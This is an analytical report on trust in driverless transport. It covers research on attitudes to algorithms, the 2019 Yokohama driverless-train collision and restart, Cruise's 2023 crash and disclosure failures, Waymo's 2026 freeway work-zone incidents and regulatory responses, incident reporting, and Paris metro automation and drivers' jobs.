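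This only partly explains the double standard for robotaxis. A pedestrian doesn't choose to be near human drivers either, and a taxi passenger has no more control over a human driver than over a computer. Robotaxis are less familiar, but that should matter less as people get used to them. Ordinary traffic is also more reciprocal, since many drivers who endanger pedestrians are pedestrians themselves at other times. With a robotaxi, a company earns money from a risk that local people bear, and familiarity won't change that.

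Drivers may also compare the machine with themselves. Svenson reported in 1981 that 88% of the American students he asked and 77% of the Swedish students considered themselves safer than the median driver in their group. In three experiments with 4,566 people, published in 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found that people's high opinion of their own driving and their distrust of algorithms led them to demand extremely safe self-driving cars. Attempts to correct these biases had little success.

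A driver who thinks she crashes half as often as average would consider a car that crashes 20% less often than average to be 60% more dangerous than she is (0.8/0.5 = 1.6). She may be right about her own driving. If a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, the other nine tenths crash only about 56% as often as the average. Most drivers can therefore be safer than the mean, which is the benchmark robotaxi studies use, even though most can't be safer than the median.

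This is a weaker reason to reject Waymo, because she would have to believe she has less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. It is also a poor reason to prefer a taxi, because she wouldn't be the one driving it.

Seeing a machine make mistakes can damage trust too. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in five experiments published in 2015. In one, about 360 people had to use application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and how wrong they were. Everyone then chose whether to earn a bonus based on the model's predictions or their own. Most people who had seen the model's errors chose their own predictions, even though the model was more accurate, while most of the others chose the model.

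Later research suggests that people don't dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, Qin and colleagues found that people tended to prefer AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. Driving hardly calls for personal treatment, so a good safety record ought to help, provided people believe it. But the experiments gave people more balanced evidence of performance than the news does, since someone in Ohio may see every serious robotaxi crash on television and none of the rides that went well.

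The research on blame is mixed. Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human and an automated system shared control of a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. But a robotaxi has no driver to blame. In 2025 De Freitas and colleagues published three experiments, with about 2,700 people, on crashes in which the self-driving car was not at fault. People still considered the car's maker more liable than a human driver in the same position. Because the car was automated, they focused on it more and thought more about what it could have done differently. This could be a serious problem for Waymo, because most of its crashes begin with somebody else's mistake.

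### Does a lower average settle the matter?

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues for deploying the cars before they are perfect. If a robotaxi hurts fewer people per mile than the drivers it replaces, every year of delay means avoidable injuries. Wider use also gives the companies more experience to learn from. The argument is strong, and anyone who rejects it should be willing to say how many extra injuries the delay is worth. But RAND also warned in 2016 that a crash by a car that wasn't ready could cause a backlash big enough to stop the industry.

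The argument assumes that robotaxis replace human drivers. Waymo says that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause more crashes overall. That figure is too low if its cars replace human-driven ones, because it would take about 5.6 robotaxi miles to produce as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the metro, any robotaxi trip adds to the danger on the road, so the figure is too high.

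Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion. If a delay like that caused a death, it wouldn't appear in a crash comparison, because the car hadn't hit anything.

Unlike a bad driver, a faulty update could affect thousands of cars at once. But a brief fault might add few crashes to the yearly total. At its recent mileage and injury rate, Waymo would have about 136 injury crashes in a year, compared with 765 for human drivers over the same distance. If an update made its cars ten times as dangerous for a week, that would add about 24 crashes, bringing the total to around 160. Someone who cares only about the number of people hurt should prefer the robotaxis even after such a week. Regulators would probably suspend the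 service anyway, and they would be right to, because when the fault appeared nobody would know how long it would last or whether the next crashes would be fatal.

The argument is weakest when a machine makes mistakes that an attentive person wouldn't. Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after several attempted fixes, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. A software fault can recur in every car until engineers find the cause, whereas human drivers who pass school buses are usually careless or in a hurry, and a fine may change their behaviour.

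A low average crash rate is a good reason to let robotaxis operate, but it doesn't excuse a fault that the company could fix. A hospital with an excellent survival rate still has to replace a faulty ventilator. Similarly, a parent in Austin could believe that Waymo makes the city's streets safer overall and still want its cars kept away from school buses until the cars reliably stop for them.

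## Accidents on driverless trains and the return to service

Railways have also had to decide when a driverless system may run again after an accident exposes a fault. The best-documented case is a low-speed collision on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, on 1 June 2019. The line is a 10.8 km people mover that serves reclaimed land and carried about 53,000 passengers a day. It opened in 1989 with drivers, switched to automatic running with crew aboard in 1992 and began unattended operation in 1994. According to the operating company, the line had never had an accident before the collision.

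### Eight seconds at Shin-Sugita

At 8.15 that Saturday evening, a five-car train with 25 passengers and no staff aboard left Shin-Sugita, the end of the line, in the wrong direction. Eight seconds later, it hit the buffer stop at 25 km/h. Engineers had designed the buffer for collisions at up to 10 km/h.

The collision injured 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021). The Japan Times (2019) had earlier reported 14 people hurt, six of them seriously. The police also counted 14, and the fire service counted 15 taken to hospital. The company later said it had too few station staff on hand to take everyone's details. The number of serious injuries also could not be certain at first, because Japanese railway reports define a serious injury as one needing more than 30 days of treatment.

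Two cables ran through the train to tell the motors which way to turn. The F cable was live for outbound trips, away from Shin-Sugita, and the R cable for inbound ones. The board reconstructed what happened:

1. The F cable had probably touched the edge of a steel rail inside the car body ever since the train was new. Vibration wore through the insulation, which was 0.4 mm thick, and the cable broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident.
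2. With neither cable live, the motor controllers kept the last direction in their memory. That was outbound, so the train carried on normally.
3. At the far end the R cable still worked, so the train changed direction and returned to Shin-Sugita.
4. The control system then set the direction to outbound again. The broken cable couldn't carry the command, and the controllers kept "inbound" in memory.
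5. The train confirmed to the station's equipment that its direction was outbound. That signal came from a different circuit, which selected the leading cab and was working properly.
6. The station's equipment sent the command to depart, and the motors drove the train into the buffer.

In its first public statement, a day later, the company said that the train had confirmed the change of direction. This was accurate but misleading, because the train had sent the confirmation signal but its motors had not changed direction.

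The train had a function to detect backward running. It compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction on the F and R cables, so when both cables were dead it had no direction to compare and didn't act. One broken cable both sent the train the wrong way and disabled the function that should have detected it. A separate system would have braked a train that ran too far towards the buffer, but it relied on an antenna in what should have been the leading car, which was now at the back. The train reached the buffer when the antenna was still 86 mm short of the stretch of track that would have triggered the brakes.

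The misleading confirmation was a deliberate design choice. The equipment was originally going to report the state of the F and R cables themselves. But trains that stopped slightly past their mark would back up automatically, which swapped the two cables for a moment and would have produced an error message. During the design meetings, the company and the manufacturer therefore switched to the other circuit, which the line's older trains already used. This avoided the unnecessary error messages but gave up a check that would probably have kept the train in the station on 1 June.

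The older trains could use that circuit safely because their motor controllers had no memory, so a broken direction cable left the train standing. Ordinary Japanese trains may have controllers with a memory, but their wiring generally powers the motors only when a direction cable is live. The new trains had controllers with a memory but used the older trains' circuit, so neither safeguard protected them against a broken direction cable.

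Nobody noticed this in 32 design reviews and 31 other design meetings. The company believed the manufacturer was responsible for the whole train, while the manufacturer believed its suppliers were responsible for the safety of their own devices. The manufacturer told investigators that it couldn't understand every function of the automatic control system, and that suppliers had kept some details secret. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) traces the fault to a motor control system modelled on trains with drivers. The detector for backward running also came from ordinary trains, where it was used to detect a train rolling slowly back on a hill.

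A driver would probably have prevented the collision, as the railway journalist Kiyoshi Umehara argued in an article on the website grape Japan. The timings support him. If the train accelerated steadily and could brake at 1 m/s², a driver who reacted within about five seconds would have stopped it before the buffer. An attendant halfway down the train might not have reached a brake in time. The accident therefore reasonably supports having someone at the controls when a train leaves a terminus, but gives weaker support for having staff aboard in general.

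### Ninety-seven days

Controllers stopped every train on the line after the collision. The safety board appointed investigators the same day, and the transport ministry soon told the country's six other operators of driverless lines to watch their trains closely at terminal stations. On the night of 3 June, ministry officials attended tests of manual driving. Passenger service resumed the next day, with drivers at the controls and gentler acceleration.

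The company couldn't run a full service this way because it had too few drivers. In its July 2019 report on the accident, the City of Yokohama put capacity at about 65% of normal and said only automatic running could restore the rest. The city owned 63% of the company, so it had a financial interest in that conclusion, but the shortage of drivers was real. The company's president said replacement buses could provide only limited help.

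On 14 June, before finishing its final report, the board gave the ministry its findings on the broken cable, the train's recorded data and the controllers' memory. The same day, the ministry held the first meeting of a council of all seven operators and two research institutes, chaired by a University of Tokyo professor. The other operators checked their own trains and found that they would stay still if a direction cable broke.

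At the second meeting, members heard that a faulty relay might also send a Yokohama train backwards by swapping the two cables. An inquiry that looked only for broken cables would have missed this. By the third meeting, on 19 July, the company had a set of changes that covered both faults, which the council's interim summary describes:

- A train can't depart if both direction cables are dead, and the station's equipment gets its confirmation from those cables.
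- The motors run only if one of the two cables is live.
- The emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both are dead.
- Trains no longer creep back automatically after overshooting. Someone has to correct the position manually.

Either of the first two changes would have prevented the accident. The third is a backup in case they fail, and the last removes the relay that could have swapped the cables. The Railway Technical Research Institute, a separate body, judged the measures effective, and other operators already used similar ones. The council agreed, but left the company to decide when to resume automatic running after its own safety checks. According to the city's report, the company would also need the national government's consent.

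Automation came back in stages, which the city's December 2019 update dates precisely:

| From | Trains | Who was watching | Share of the usual number of trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Driven manually | Driver | About 60% |
| 31 August | Automatic | Safety staff aboard | 65% |
| 6 September | Unattended | Staff on the platforms at each end of the line | 98% |
| 5 October | Unattended | Control centre | Not yet full |
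| 2 December | Unattended | Control centre | 100% |

Unattended operation resumed on 6 September, 97 days after the accident. The company had followed the same order as when the line was new, moving from drivers to automatic trains with staff aboard and then to trains with no staff aboard. That had taken five years the first time. In 2019, staff rode the automatic trains for only six days, which was too short to reveal much about rare faults but could at least show whether the altered trains worked in ordinary service. After that, the platform staff were stationed where the accident had happened.

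Neighbourhood associations in the two wards along the line heard an explanation of the decision on 17 and 20 September, when unattended trains were already running, so they had no say in it.

The safety board published an interim report in February 2020 and its final report a year later, 17 months after unattended trains had returned. The early return was less rash than it looks because the immediate cause was unusually easy to confirm. When investigators cut the same cable on another train in the depot and set its direction to outbound, the train moved inbound. Engineers could then test the repair against the fault that had caused the accident.

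The design process was harder to repair. The people at the 63 meetings had missed one dangerous combination of parts, so they might have missed others. The company then analyzed the whole automatic system for hazards and found no further problems, though it was checking trains it had already approved. In its final recommendations, the board addressed this wider weakness by calling on the ministry to make railways and manufacturers settle who is responsible for the whole system before design begins, then search systematically for hazards and verify the result.

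### Osaka, Kuala Lumpur and Washington

Other railways have taken very different amounts of time to restore automatic running, and one of them never withdrew it.

| Accident | Harm | Who drove afterwards | Return of automatic running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2009 | 9 killed | Operators, manually | Red Line in December 2024, other lines in 2025 |
| Osaka, 1993 | More than 200 hurt | Crews returned to the trains | Unattended again by 2019 |
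| Yokohama, 2019 | 17 hurt | Drivers | Unattended after 97 days |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | More than 200 hurt | Trains stayed driverless | Never withdrawn |

The Osaka accident resembled Yokohama's. A driverless train on the New Tram failed to stop at a terminal station and hit the buffer. The Japan Times reported that investigators blamed a system malfunction. In both cities the danger was the end of the track rather than another train, so the signalling that keeps trains apart couldn't prevent either accident. The New Tram has since returned to unattended operation. The Japanese council's 2019 comparison of operators notes an attendant aboard only for the Disney resort's monorail.

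On 24 May 2021, an empty train that a staff member was driving manually collided with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers in a tunnel on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line. The transport ministry's inquiry mainly blamed the driver for going the wrong way, so putting drivers on every train would have been an odd response. But automatic lines still need manual driving for tests, faults and recovery, and staff who do it only occasionally may get less practice than those who drive every day. The accident is therefore evidence against assuming that a human driver is always a safe fallback.

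Public anger in Malaysia had more to do with the people in charge. Within two days the government dismissed the chairman of the state company that owned the line, after a press conference that many Malaysians considered flippant. The driverless trains were still allowed to operate.

In Washington, operators were already aboard when a faulty track circuit hid a train from the control system and another train hit it. After the collision, the transit agency told operators to drive manually on every line. This gave passengers limited extra protection, because manually driven trains relied on the same track circuits to keep their distance. The operator of the striking train had applied the emergency brake, but too late. Manual driving did make operators pay closer attention to the track.

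Federal investigators published their findings in 2010, so uncertainty about the cause can't explain why Washington took more than 15 years to restore automatic driving across its network. The deaths probably made everyone more cautious. Washington was probably also under less pressure to restore automation, because it already employed an operator for every train and could provide a full service without it, whereas Yokohama was losing a third of its capacity. So Yokohama's return to automation after 97 days doesn't necessarily mean that its passengers or officials trusted it more.

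### What a staffed restart needs

Yokohama could restart within three days because its driverless trains still had driving controls and the company still had some people who knew how to use them. An operator that saves money by removing the controls or letting its last drivers' training lapse would have to keep the line closed until engineers had repaired the automatic system. That would put more pressure on investigators to approve the repair quickly.

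Manual driving also has to be safe enough. On the Seaside Line, manually driven trains still had a separate track and automatic protection against excessive speed. Drivers had to watch for one unexplained fault, which would occur at low speed in a place where anyone facing forwards would notice it. A driver is much less useful against a fault that nobody can see from the cab, as Washington's operators learned.

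It was easier to act because one company ran the trains, employed the controllers and drivers, and could stop the whole line at once. Passengers didn't have to work out whether the cable, the motor controller or the design meetings were to blame before anyone acted. The company separately sought compensation from the train's manufacturer. But the accident also shows that an operator can be publicly accountable for a train without understanding how all its parts fit together.

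The other operators helped in a way a regulator alone couldn't. They ran similar trains, knew which checks had worked, and had good reason to find any shared fault, since a second accident would have damaged confidence in their lines too. The same interest could have tempted them to declare the problem solved too soon, but an outside assessment by the research institute gave some protection against that.

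The safety board was separate from the operator and the manufacturer, and its legal purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. That may have encouraged the frank answers it received about who had misunderstood what. It commissioned outside tests on the cable and could compare the company's account with recordings from the train and the station. The board belongs to the transport ministry, so it wasn't entirely separate from government, but it addressed its recommendations to the transport minister and published them. In Malaysia, the government had the transport ministry itself run the Kuala Lumpur inquiry, so a government ministry judged a state-owned railway.

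None of these cases shows that every part of the arrangement is necessary. Kuala Lumpur kept its driverless service without a staffed restart, and Washington had an independent investigator but still waited 15 years. A staffed restart mainly gives engineers time to find the fault while passengers continue to travel, so officials don't have to choose between closing the line and trusting a system they don't yet understand.

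### Did trust return too?

Yokohama's driverless trains returned to service, but it is much harder to show that passengers felt safe in them. The article on grape Japan, published about a month after the accident, said that fears about driverless trains had not abated, but it cited no survey. It also reported Tokyo Metro's view that a train must have a driver aboard for emergencies. Nobody seems to have asked the same Seaside Line passengers about driverless trains before and after the collision.

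Ridership wouldn't answer the question either. The line was short of trains until December 2019, and by the following spring the pandemic was keeping people at home across Japan. Many passengers also had few convenient alternatives, so some may have returned while still nervous.

There is better evidence that officials accepted the system. The city kept working on a second track at Kanazawa-Hakkei, although the accident delayed the work. The city's 2025 review of the company records no accidents in the year to March 2025. It also records a joint emergency drill with police and firefighters at Shinsugita station, where the train had hit the buffer.

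## Robotaxi incidents and the response of companies and regulators

After a driverless train in Yokohama ran the wrong way, its operator put drivers back at the controls within three days. A robotaxi company can stop its cars just as quickly, but it has few drivers to take over, and outsiders often depend on the company to learn what went wrong. Cruise lost its California permits three weeks after one of its cars badly injured a woman. Waymo lost access to the state's freeways after a series of incidents, though it says its cars hit nobody.

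### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet in the city. The fire department had already logged more than 50 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way. So Cruise was short of goodwill by the evening of 2 October, when this happened at Fifth and Market Streets:

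1. A woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The driver fled.
2. The Cruise car braked, but too late to lose much speed, and hit her at about 19 mph.
3. It stopped with her underneath.
4. Its software wrongly classed the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car's instructions were to pull out of traffic rather than stay where it was.
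5. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching nearly 8 mph, before it stopped again.

The engineering consultancy Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argued in 2024 that a careful driver would also have slowed down earlier, when they saw a pedestrian still in the crossing.

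Cruise staff learned within hours that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise planned to play the video and let officials draw their own conclusions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. Cruise told journalists that the car had braked hard to reduce the impact, and kept giving that account after its managers knew about the dragging. Its written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

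According to the DMV, the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. It learned from another agency that the car had moved again, and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled all 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned.

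In findings published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution.

### Was it the crash or the cover-up?

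The car caused the woman's injuries from the second impact and the dragging, and Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. The company's poor disclosure injured nobody but led to about $2.1 million in penalties: the criminal fine, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. In these payments, the crash cost Cruise more than the poor disclosure, but the suspension cost far more than either.

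The DMV knew from the first day that a Cruise car had hit a badly injured pedestrian, and it let the cars run for three more weeks. The first impact alone evidently wasn't enough for the DMV to suspend Cruise's permits. It is harder to say whether the dragging would have been enough if Cruise had described it honestly, because the DMV discovered the dragging and the omission from the same video. Based on the DMV's two stated grounds, I think honest disclosure would have led to a shorter suspension or a smaller fleet.

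The suspension was only one reason Cruise ended. In 2024 the company returned to the road in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston with people at the wheel, but it never carried the public without a driver again. General Motors withdrew its funding that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and cost of building up the business, so a profitable company might have survived the same scandal.

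### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The first known entries into closed roads came five months later.

| 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
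| June | | New software for all 3,871 cars; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Another software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California's order and Waymo's national pause, both on 11 November |

The spring entries come from Waymo's own report to the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo gave two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car can detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi sped through a work zone in May with police in pursuit.

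Waymo called the May restriction voluntary in a statement published by Quartz (2026). The June software was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

The repair didn't last. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These are probably among the eight incidents in the autumn count.

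The next day, highway patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, driving slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Police usually do this so that somebody can clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to get past. It briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and an officer swerved in front to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Another driver filmed the encounter, and the video spread widely.

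Waymo's 6 November update was supposed to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes a crew had closed with cones.

California's order, which took effect on 11 November, bars Waymo from driverless service and testing on the state's freeways. The DMV had concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones where people and equipment were present. The DMV told KQED that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective steps that followed the May incidents.

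Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas where it offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company wanted to "evaluate our performance". Its cars could still use city streets, and it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The public learned of the order on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

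Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with at least 24 entries in two states over seven months, a period that included two repairs. The cars may still have handled nearly all closures correctly. Nobody has published how many they passed without trouble, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or compare it with that of human drivers, who also sometimes drive into work zones.

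On 19 November Waymo filed a recall over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. It applied to 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and at the end of the month the only remedy was still to keep them off freeways. California will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter, that means the cars must reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has given no timetable.

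### School buses, emergency crews and power cuts

Waymo's trouble with school buses followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Austin's school district noticed because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. Waymo updated every car before it filed the recall in December 2025. But Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

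Police and ambulance crews were the first to notice robotaxis blocking their way. California responded with the deadlines described earlier for companies to respond and move their cars. San Diego's council also called for more safeguards (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

Waymo's other November recall concerned how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. The car then failed to stay stopped, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

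Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that cars waited in the road, in view of anyone driving through the city. Waymo suspended service overnight, then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively without requesting confirmation.

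China had a larger stoppage on 31 March 2026, when about 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, stranding some passengers on elevated highways. The police, alerted by calls from the public, blamed a system fault and reported no injuries. Bloomberg reported the following month that the national authorities had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. If so, the failure of Baidu's cars led to restrictions on other companies too, whereas California's order restricted only Waymo.

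### One fault, thousands of cars

Waymo put the share of recalled cars with the work-zone defect at 100%, because every car that could drive on freeways ran the same software. In an ordinary recall, a bad batch of parts may affect only a small share of the cars.

Shared software also makes mistakes cluster. Suppose one human driver in 1,000 misreads a particular lane closure. If drivers make mistakes independently, the chance that three in a row misread it is one in a billion. But if three identical robotaxis approach the closure in similar traffic and the first misreads it, the other two probably will too. That is presumably why seven cars went astray on one day in May, and three on each of two days in November.

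A fault can also go unnoticed while a fleet is small. Cruise estimated that, if it had not repaired its cars, a collision like the one in October 2023 could have caused serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million driverless miles. Waymo's fleet drives about 3.9 million miles a week, so at the same rate it would have such a collision about once every 3 to 26 weeks.

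A company that owns its robotaxis can also fix them quickly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 cars away from roads where this might happen again. Other drivers learn very little when one person makes a mistake in a flood, but Waymo could apply the lesson to its whole fleet without waiting for thousands of owners to visit a garage.

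Keeping cars away from a hazard is much easier than getting them to handle it, though. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within a day without knowing why they had misread the cones. A software fix has to work for closures that differ in layout, lighting and traffic. If the cars wrongly entered one closure in 1,000, they would have to handle about 3,000 in a row correctly to show, with 95% confidence, that an update had lowered the rate. Engineers can replay recorded closures in simulation, but a road crew may set out its cones in a way that was never recorded.

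Repairs can also conflict with each other. Cruise's car dragged the woman because it moved to clear the road, which is usually the right thing to do after a minor collision. In its school bus filing, Waymo mentions features designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Such a feature could plausibly make a stopped car move off too soon, so a company under pressure to stop blocking ambulances might introduce that fault. Railway engineers rarely face this choice, because keeping a train stopped is nearly always safe.

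### What companies have to report

US robotaxi companies report to several agencies, each with its own purpose:

| Recipient | What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Crashes involving a death, hospital treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag | Five days |
| NHTSA | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of damage | Monthly |
| NHTSA | A safety defect and the planned remedy | Five working days after the company decides there is one |
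| California DMV | Collisions causing injury or property damage | Ten days |
| California's utilities regulator | Trips, mileage and other service data | Quarterly |

The crash deadlines come from the version of NHTSA's order that took effect in June 2025. When Cruise filed its misleading report, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. The short deadline did not prevent Cruise from omitting information, and a slower report with the video attached would have been more useful.

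The federal crash-reporting rules also don't cover most of what got Waymo into trouble in 2026, because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything or blocks an ambulance hasn't crashed. Waymo did tell NHTSA about its cars entering closed freeway lanes, but in recall reports, after its own safety board had decided that the entries were a defect. By then, a regulator may have learned more from a motorist's phone video than from the company. California's April 2026 rules partly close this gap by requiring reports of system failures and of cars that get stuck in the road.

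Aviation has a better model for incident reporting. Pilots and controllers in the United States can report near misses to a confidential programme run by NASA, and those who report promptly get some protection from penalties. A similar programme for robotaxis could record every time a vehicle enters a closed lane, along with how many closures vehicles handle correctly. Companies would have less reason to fear reporting an embarrassing incident if their competitors had to do the same.

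### Restarting without drivers

Yokohama's staffed restart took 97 days, while Waymo resumed driverless freeway trips in June after 37 days. Waymo tests with specialists at the wheel, but its recall report doesn't mention a stage after the repair when specialists rode with paying passengers.

Waymo could hardly switch its whole fleet to human drivers, as the Yokohama railway did. If its 4,488 cars each ran 20 hours every day, it would need nearly 16,000 full-time drivers, and Yokohama was short of drivers for a single line with a handful of trains. Waymo instead restricts its cars to city streets, where they can still complete many of the same trips, though more slowly. This gives it time to fix the fault, much as manual driving did in Yokohama. It works only if the fault is confined to one kind of road, and Cruise's fault was not.

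The bigger difference is that an outside institute and rival operators reviewed Yokohama's repair before unattended running resumed. NHTSA, by contrast, doesn't approve a recall repair before the company uses it, and Waymo's recall report describes only decisions by its own committees. An outside test might not have caught the problem, but it would at least have required somebody other than Waymo to ask how the new software handled an unfamiliar closure.

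Engineers in Yokohama could also confirm the cause and the repair more easily. They could cut the cable on a similar train and watch it go the wrong way, then repeat the test after the repair. Waymo has no single component it can test this way. A staffed restart would therefore suit its problem well, because specialists could correct mistakes while the cars encountered hundreds of real closures. California's order allows this, since it restricts only driverless cars.

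### Repeated faults and single accidents

A single serious accident can change public opinion quickly. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. That spring AAA found that 73% of US drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up ten points from late 2017. A fatal Tesla crash, also in March, may have contributed to the increase. Fear was nearly as high a year later, but by 2025 the shock had mostly worn off.

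Repeated faults seem to matter more to regulators than rare accidents. A rare accident may be bad luck, but a fault that returns after a repair gives regulators reason to doubt the company's next repair. Suppose a regulator is 80% confident that a company is competent, and that a competent company's repairs work 90% of the time but a weak company's only half the time. The regulator's confidence should fall to 44% after one failed repair and 14% after two. If the company instead has a serious crash of a kind that weak companies have twice as often as competent ones, confidence should fall only to 67%. These inputs are invented, but the order of the results holds for a wide range of plausible ones.

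California's treatment of Waymo fits this reasoning. The company kept its city permits after fatal crashes, though a human driver had started the chain of events in the two described earlier. After two attempted repairs, the DMV ordered it off freeways over incidents that had injured nobody. The DMV may simply have thought that a road worker would be killed next, which would justify the order even if it still trusted Waymo's engineers.

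The effect on the public is less clear. The freeway trouble may have contributed to the worsening impression of Waymo that YouGov found in 2026. But most people never see a closed-lane report, and such faults are harder to picture than a woman under a car. Repeated faults probably reach the public mainly through videos like the one from Interstate 280, which was alarming even though no one was injured.

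The Cruise case doesn't settle the question, because a long run of nuisance incidents, a serious accident and the company's misleading account of it all came within a few months. San Francisco voters' support for robotaxis later rose, which suggests that they blamed Cruise for the accident more than they blamed driverless cars in general. Waymo can't count on people making the same distinction, because it is now the company most Americans think of when they hear the word "robotaxi".

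## Jobs, streets and who gets to decide

A robotaxi company could fix every fault in its software and still face drivers who expect to lose their income and cities that want control of their own streets. Driverless metros threatened jobs too. The Paris metro operator RATP settled with its drivers four years before the first driverless train carried passengers on Line 1.

### Two hundred and fifty drivers

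Line 1 was the most crowded line on the Paris metro, with about 750,000 passengers a day, and it employed around 250 drivers. Automation would leave none of them with a train to drive. According to Rail Engineer, RATP had recruited many of them as graduates and didn't want to lose their skills. Talks with the unions began in 2007 and produced three main options:

- Move to another line and keep driving.
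- Stay on Line 1 until the conversion was complete and then retire, an option meant for older drivers.
- Retrain for a more senior job in the control centre or the stations.

RATP's own managers give a slightly flattering account of the order of events. In *Automation of Paris’ oldest metro line*, Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues (2012) state that RATP would go ahead only once it had resolved the staffing issues, and they date the agreement to 2007. But RATP's board had approved the project in 2004 and the regional transport authority in 2005, so the unions were probably negotiating the terms of automation rather than whether it would happen.

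Those terms included plenty of notice. The conversion finished at the end of 2012, five years after the agreement, so some older drivers would have retired by then anyway. RATP also put people who had worked on the line into the project's management and had current staff represented at every stage. They raised practical problems, such as how a driver could walk safely through a depot where trains moved by themselves.

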